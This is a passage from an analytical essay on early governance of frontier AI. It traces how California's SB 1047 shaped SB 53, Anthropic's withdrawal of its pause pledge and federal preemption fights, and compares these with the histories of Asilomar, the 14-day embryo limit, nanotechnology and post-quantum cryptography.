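| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Vanished. New York's legislature passed a similar ban, then removed it. |

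The best-supported causal claim in these histories is that one Californian bill, SB 1047, shaped another, SB 53. Wiener wrote both, and two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California, also sponsored SB 53. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. CalCompute is especially strong evidence of influence because a public cluster has little to do with preventing catastrophes, so a drafter starting from scratch would have been unlikely to combine the two.

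The changes also cast doubt on Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He had objected to singling out the largest models, yet he signed a law that keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. Most of the dropped provisions could have cost companies money or delayed products, which fits the industry's objections better than Newsom's. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million in computation.

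The new law had other sources besides SB 1047. By 2025 the leading companies already published safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul the year before, 16 companies had promised to do so. Legislators could have made that practice mandatory without Wiener's first bill. The veto also led to the expert report, which gave the second bill support that the first had lacked. SB 1047 evidently supplied much of the new law's content, while the companies' existing practice made the safety framework requirement easier to accept.

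Ordinary persistence describes SB 53 better than Kingdon's policy windows do. The same legislator returned the next year with a weaker bill, and no obvious shock explains its passage. It became law more than six months before Mythos and more than nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 had taken its final form. California's failed SB 1047 had influenced this first version, which included a similar ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with SB 53, which had become law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers.

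Illinois went further with SB 315. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says its distinctive feature is annual independent compliance audits, beginning in 2028. In its June 2026 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute called it "America's strongest AI safety bill". The return of audits shows that a provision rejected in one state can pass in another two years later. The audit provision is weaker evidence of borrowing than CalCompute, because auditing is a standard tool in finance and many people were proposing it for AI. Illinois legislators also passed the bill within weeks of the Mythos announcement, which may have helped.

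The evidence that early proposals shaped later law is strong for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act and moderate for the Illinois audits. All three are now law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, RAISE follows in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. It is too early to tell whether any of them has reduced risk.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires began as voluntary promises. Anthropic, the company best known for them, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since weakened it. The 2023 version included an if-then commitment to pause training more powerful models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Advocates cited this commitment as proof that a developer could accept limits before anyone knew when they would apply.

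In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that one company's pause does little for safety if a less careful rival carries on. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when the pledge was easiest to make because the capabilities that might trigger it still seemed distant.

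SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent this, because it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks. California had required developers to have the kind of policy Anthropic had, but had not set any of its contents. Voluntary frameworks therefore shaped the law, but the law did not secure the strongest promise in any of them.

In November, Amodei revived the idea of a compulsory delay by proposing a waiting period. The waiting period would also bind competitors, which addresses the company's objection to pausing alone. But it would end after a fixed time, whereas the delay in the original pledge depended on whether the safeguards were ready.

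### How agreement gave way to party division

Early AI bills attracted support from both parties, and advocates have hoped to keep that support. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this agreement arose and why it might not last. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, then examined the debates behind four laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Of the legislators who answered, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The parties disagreed about methods. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support building government expertise in AI. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators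 contacted took part, so the results may mostly reflect the views of legislators already interested in AI.

That last difference matters for anyone who wants to prepare governments before a crisis. Many Republican legislators apparently saw building a competent testing office as expanding government, which they opposed on principle, even though it may seem like a modest step that leaves the hard choices until later.

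The Idaho case shows that winning over both parties can mean giving up a bill's original purpose. In 2019 a Republican legislator introduced a bill on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. It would have required proof that the software was free from bias. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when judges release people without bail, helped to draft it. When other Republicans denied that there was any racial bias to correct, the sponsor began to talk about transparency instead. The bill passed unanimously, without the requirement on bias.

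Illinois is a more encouraging example. Its 2019 law required employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators also required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The first law led to a stronger one, but some Republicans who had accepted the notification rule voted against the reporting requirement. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such early agreement is often a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side accepts a weak rule as a first step while the other hopes no further rules will follow.

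They also describe a tactic they call subsystem shopping, in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favourable politics. Colorado's legislators split along party lines in 2021 over AI in insurance, a familiar fight between insurers and civil rights groups. A year later, a tougher bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. It covered schools as well as the police, and six academics testified or wrote in favour of it. Presenting advanced AI as a cybersecurity problem uses the same tactic, since both parties already accept that the government should defend computer networks.

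Jacobson and colleagues have no data after 2022, so they can only argue about what followed. They expect division to grow as developers lobby more effectively and proposals become more specific. Earlier voting records provide some evidence for this. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. At first, the parties voted together more on AI than on other subjects, but by 2022 AI votes were more partisan than the average vote.

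The parties split mainly on consumer protection bills, which Democrats were more likely to vote for. Votes on bills to promote the AI industry showed no clear pattern. There were so few votes that a couple of contentious bills could account for much of the trend. But if the trend is real, the parties had begun to divide before ChatGPT was released and before most legislators had heard about catastrophic risk. Advocates may therefore face party conflict even if they avoid the subject of catastrophe.

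In 2026, too, party only partly explains who supports AI regulation. Republican voters and activists have supported government testing of AI, and the SAFE Act has a sponsor from each party. The sharpest conflict, over whether states may regulate AI at all, has divided Republicans.

### The campaigns to override state laws

State AI laws prompted a campaign to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

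Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order can still deter legislators in other states, but this is difficult to detect because there is no record of the bills they decide not to introduce.

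The Great American AI Act of June 2026 was a third attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws, this time for three years instead of ten. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal duties for developers in exchange. State laws seem the most likely reason for the change. Companies that faced different rules in California and New York had a reason to accept a federal law, and legislators who wanted federal safety rules could offer preemption in return.

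This would be an indirect way for early proposals to shape later law, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Supporters of preemption have complained about a patchwork of state rules, so they clearly had state laws in mind. But the federal duties also came only two months after Mythos, which could explain them just as well. By December 2026 the three main federal bills all left stronger state laws in place, which made SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 a minimum for Congress to build on. None of the federal bills had passed, and a later compromise could still trade the state laws away.

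## What happened when other technologies were governed early?

The AI laws that grew out of early proposals are at most a few years old, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. Efforts to govern other technologies have longer records. Scientists and governments tried to prepare early for genetic engineering in the 1970s, human embryo research in the 1980s, nanotechnology in the 2000s and code-breaking quantum computers from 2015. All four efforts changed law or official policy, although the danger that prompted them was not always real.

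### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new toxins or combined their DNA with that of animal viruses.

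About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. Their published statement matched precautions to estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The scientists also wrote that later research might show that many of the hazards were smaller than they suspected.

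The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, but companies did not have to follow them because NIH did not fund their work. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend the rules to industry but passed none.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and by the early 1980s had exempted most routine experiments. Many scientists say the change was a response to evidence, such as the conclusion of a 1977 meeting of infectious disease specialists that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists' fear of legislation and the prospect of foreign competition also drove the change. Both explanations can be true, since people can have self-interested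 reasons to accept a correct finding.

The finding seems to have been correct. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without any known harm to public health. Containment could explain the lack of harm in the early years, but not in the decades after NIH relaxed the rules, when far more laboratories did such work. The original fear was therefore probably exaggerated, at least for ordinary experiments. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the record offers little evidence on whether fears about them were exaggerated too.

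### Regulating the product or the process

Once companies wanted to plant modified crops, governments needed rules for fields and food as well as laboratories. In 1986 the Reagan administration published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and agencies. American officials were to judge a modified tomato mainly by the same standards as any other tomato, an approach known as regulating the product. The European Community chose instead to regulate the process. Its 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms required special authorisation for any crop made with genetic engineering, whatever the crop's traits.

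Neither the United States nor Europe followed Asilomar completely. The NIH guidelines applied to a technique, recombinant DNA, so they were closer to the later European approach. The United States, which wrote these first rules, dropped their technique-based approach within ten years.

The European directive initially allowed modified crops, so its frame alone does not explain why Europe later turned against them. European authorities had approved more than a dozen modified products by 1998. British supermarkets sold clearly labelled tomato purée from modified tomatoes in 1996, and it sold well at first. But in March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official reassurance that beef was safe. That autumn, American shipments of mixed modified and ordinary soya reached European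 ports. Campaigners and newspapers connected the soya to the BSE crisis, and shops withdrew modified food. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals. The European Union authorised no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004.

The process frame still mattered because it required an authorisation for every new crop, which those governments could try to block when the member states voted. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that most modified foods needed no approval before sale, so worried politicians had no comparable vote. Trade also contributed to the split. American farmers exported large amounts of maize and soya and quickly adopted the new seeds, whereas many European farmers had less to gain from them. In their 2009 book *When Cooperation Fails*, Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer attribute the split to a similar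 mixture of economic interests, institutions, culture and chance events such as the BSE scandal, and argue that each side then found its system hard to change.

Gene editing provides the clearest evidence that an early legal category can constrain later decisions. The technique can change a plant's DNA without adding any from another species, and some of the resulting plants are indistinguishable from those that conventional breeding could produce. In 2018 the European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the EU's rules for genetically modified organisms, which legislators had written before the technique existed. The Commission proposed exempting many of these plants in 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on a version of the exemption in December 2025.

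The American frame also produced odd results. The Food and Drug Administration treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug because that was the existing law it could apply. The agency took about 20 years to approve the fish. In 2016 Congress required companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients in food, a small move towards the European position. Public opinion could therefore override the American frame too, although this took much longer than in Europe.

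A committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence, in a 2016 report, that genetically modified crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. It did find that weeds resistant to the herbicides used on modified crops had become a serious problem for farmers.

AI legislators face a similar choice between process rules and product rules. A computing threshold such as California's is a process rule, because it depends on how a developer made the model, while a test of the model's hacking skill is a product rule. Gene editing shows that a process rule can come to treat two nearly identical products differently, and a computing threshold can already do the same.

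### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Because IVF can produce more embryos than doctors implant, scientists could study human embryos outside the body, but nobody had decided which research to allow. In 1982, the British government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended creating a licensing authority and making it a crime to do research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

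The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis, appears at around that time. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, which is some reason to say it is not yet an individual. The members did not claim that this settled the embryo's moral status. They wanted a precise limit partly, as they wrote, "to allay public anxiety", and a number of days is easy to check. Three of the 16 members opposed research on embryos altogether. An American ethics board had already proposed the same limit in 1979, but the United States never made it national law.

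The limit nearly failed in Britain as well. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but opponents used up the time it needed to become law. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, and researchers began a long campaign to explain how their work could help infertile couples and families with inherited diseases. In April 1990, days before a decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid such a disease. The Commons then voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the limit. *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), by the sociologist Michael Mulkay, describes how the campaign won over an initially hostile Parliament.

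The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 turned Warnock's recommendation into law almost unchanged, and Parliament kept the limit when it revised the Act in 2008. Of the four early proposals, this one led most directly to a statute. At least 12 countries had the limit in law by 2016, according to an article in *Nature* by Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston.

For three decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos to 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The limit now prevented research that scientists wanted to do, for instance on why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks. Hyun and colleagues argued that the rule had always been a tool of public policy and not a moral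 boundary, so governments could reasonably revise it. An obvious objection is that a limit does little to restrain research if governments move it as soon as scientists reach it.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited work in 2021. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator backed the same limit the following year. Scientists can also build structures from stem cells that resemble embryos about two weeks old. No fertilisation takes place, so a rule that counts days from fertilisation is hard to apply to them.

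Evidence cannot show whether the feared harm was real, because opponents of the research objected to using embryos at all. People who believe an embryo has the moral status of a person think the harm began on the first day. But the limit had observable effects. A legislature that had voted heavily for a ban came to permit the research, and scientists kept to the limit after they became able to exceed it.

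### Nanotechnology and research on social effects

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Around 2000, people feared that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control, a scenario known as "grey goo". They also feared that ordinary manufactured particles might be toxic to workers or consumers who breathed them in.

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also required agencies to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns, to combine that work with laboratory research as far as possible, and to consult the public through methods such as citizens' panels. The concerns it listed included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress made this request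 for research on superhuman AI 19 years before ChatGPT, but the federal AI strategies of 2016 to 2020 show little sign of it.

Some of the money went to the research centre at Arizona State University where Guston developed his version of anticipatory governance. His colleague Erik Fisher had earlier spent about three years in an engineering laboratory in Colorado, regularly asking researchers what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected. Fisher reported that these conversations led the researchers to change some experiments and safety practices. He later organised similar visits to more than 20 laboratories in several countries, which also reportedly changed decisions.

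These studies are the best evidence that the programme changed what happened in laboratories, but the laboratories had agreed to take part, the visiting scholars often judged their own influence, and there was seldom a comparable laboratory without a visitor. The changes were also mostly small, such as a safer procedure or a reconsidered material. Larger changes may be too much to expect from a conversation with a graduate student who did not choose the laboratory's direction.

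The effect on regulation is harder to find. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office examined 119 projects that agencies had counted as research on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks and found that 22 were not primarily about those risks. The same year, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made. In an interim review, the agency estimated that companies had left out about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on the market. It made some reporting compulsory in 2017, more than 13 years after the Act. The European Union went further and required cosmetics companies to label nanoscale ingredients from 2013, but not because of the American programme.

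Grey goo did not appear, and by 2004 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, was writing that useful molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines. The concern about particles was more justified. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos, and in 2013 the US workplace safety institute recommended a strict exposure limit. Toxicologists identified this danger by asking the same questions they ask about any new dust.

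The voluntary reporting programme is the case most directly relevant to AI. Officials who expect companies to report their most dangerous models voluntarily are relying on the same method that missed most nanomaterials. But there are far fewer AI developers to watch, so officials would notice much sooner if a company didn't report.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Banks, governments and messaging apps protect information with mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve several of them quickly. No such machine existed, and researchers were unsure anyone would ever build one, a lecturer in secure systems recalls in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

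The danger could still justify acting early, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. Information is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a government in 2026 expects to finish replacing its encryption in 2035 and has files that must stay secret for ten years. Then *x* + *y* is 19 years, and the last files it encrypts the old way must stay secret until 2045. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that some experts expected a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years, or between 2034 and 2044. A computer that arrived at any time in that range could expose files that still had to be secret. If the government finished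 in 2030, only a computer that arrived before 2040 could do so.

The NSA began urging preparation for quantum computing in 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. The following year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break, and to attack one another's designs. It received 82 submissions. In 2022, two researchers broke a promising candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST had made it a standard. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

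The US government set deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography before the standards were ready, and later brought them forward. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the NSA aimed to move national security systems to the new algorithms by 2035. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of 22 June, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gave civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to protect how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The order justifies these deadlines entirely by the threat from quantum computers and does not mention AI.

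AI became a second reason for the change on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to accelerate it immediately because frontier AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". But in a joint statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director judged, after consulting the companies, that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

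Neither statement identifies the companies, the affected systems, or the computing power an attack would need. A US official declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Wang (2026), in the personal blog post *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, guesses that the discovery weakens a common form of elliptic curve cryptography and that the agency had long known of the flaw. Wang bases this on which older methods the agency still allows in the meantime, which is suggestive but far from proof. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

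The official also said the warning did not concern a discovery that Anthropic had published two days earlier. An unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical approach to some of the mathematics behind two of the new replacement standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Anthropic said the approach posed no practical threat but made the company somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run. Cryptographers who reviewed the work advised organisations to keep migrating, since the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break. One recommended combining several kinds of encryption, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all.

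Preparation for one danger thus helped with another. Without the work that began in 2015, the NSA would have had to tell people to abandon some of their encryption with no tested replacement to offer. By December, about 70 percent of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection, according to a figure WSVN attributes to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The internet company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. The AI disclosures do not explain all of the hurry, since the NSA (2026) had announced new measures against quantum computers on 1 October.

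Encryption in equipment is harder to replace than encryption on websites. Some devices check their own software with methods built into the hardware, so their owners may have to buy new devices. Starting early has not solved this problem. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a quantum computer can break widely used encryption, which was the original danger.

### The cases that nobody records

These four cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample of early action in general. Historians write about meetings that led to something, and they usually overlook committees that warned of a danger that never arrived or drafted a rule that no legislature took up.

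If historians write about successes more often than failures, early governance can look much more successful than it was. Suppose people made 100 serious attempts to govern a technology early, and 20 produced lasting rules. If historians wrote about 15 of the successes and only 8 of the failures, the success rate in their accounts would be about 65 percent, when the true rate was 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

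Unnecessary preparation is better documented when it is expensive. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and it stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. Books and official reviews have examined that episode. Smaller precautions that proved unnecessary, such as safety cabinets a laboratory bought in 1977, have not received the same attention.

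Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, looked for past efforts resembling AI safety work, in which people acted years ahead against a danger nobody had yet experienced. In two case studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015, she examined Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard. Asilomar is only a partial match, because biologists in 1975 were worried about experiments they could have done within months, not a technology decades away.

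Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret are a closer match. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep his patent secret so that Germany could not use it. After German chemists discovered fission in late 1938, he asked physicists in other countries to stop publishing related results. A French team refused and published in April 1939. In 1940, Szilard convinced Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think the secrecy slowed the German programme, while others point out that German scientists had evidence of the impurity problem anyway.

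Szilard was right about the danger, but his foresight had mixed results, since he also helped persuade President Roosevelt to start the research that led to the American bomb. We also can't infer much about how often such warnings are correct from one physicist with unusual judgement. Others may have kept discoveries secret for fear of weapons that turned out to be impossible, and few people would have had a reason to write about those cases.

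A fairer test would start with warnings instead of outcomes. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, published roughly 750 studies. A researcher could draw 50 at random, identify the warnings in each, and trace what Congress did and whether the harm occurred. The sample would include the failures, though it would still leave out dangers that nobody in Washington had noticed.

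### Conditions that AI shares and lacks

With that caution, the cases suggest some conditions that help early rules last. The table compares these conditions with those of frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| | Recombinant DNA | 14-day limit | Nanotechnology | Post-quantum cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could use to secure compliance | NIH grants | Licences and criminal law | Little at first | Federal purchasing and binding orders to agencies | Fines in the EU and some states; mostly voluntary federal measures |
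| How easy compliance was to check | Fairly easy: listed precautions | Very easy: a count of days | Hard: companies disputed what counted | Fairly easy: approved algorithms | Easy for training compute, hard for loss of control |
| Cost to those affected at the start | Delay and new facilities | Almost none | Little, as little was compulsory | High, but the service stays the same | Possible delays to valuable products |
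| Time before the rule was needed | Months | 32 years | A few years for toxic particles | Unknown; 36 years from Shor's result to the 2030 deadline | Unknown, perhaps very short |
| Who could revise it | NIH | Parliament | Existing regulators | NIST and the NSA | The Commission in the EU, legislatures in US states |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but comparing the 14-day limit with Anthropic's pledge to pause training suggests that the burden of compliance is important. Both were easy to accept at first, but embryologists obeyed the limit when they reached it in 2016, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge. The limit was law in Britain, so no British laboratory could gain by ignoring it, while the pledge bound only Anthropic. This favours putting a commitment into law while it is still easy to accept, which may not be the case for AI companies much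 longer.

AI has some of the favourable conditions. It has few leading developers, and CAISI already has testing agreements with them. The NSA's experience with encryption also shows that a government can develop technical standards with outside experts and change its deadlines when the evidence changes. Patching software is particularly similar to replacing encryption, because customers keep the same product in a safer form. That may be why the 2026 patching proposals met so little resistance.

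A rule that delays a model, or stops AI systems from doing research, is different because it withholds something that companies want to use or sell. Asilomar's scientists accepted such a delay, but they had little commercial interest at stake. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, the year after the meeting, and most of the researchers depended on public grants that NIH could withdraw. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, and a delay of a few months could cost them billions of dollars in revenue. In his 2008 article, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to act early on new dangers because he thought it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field, as they already do in frontier AI.
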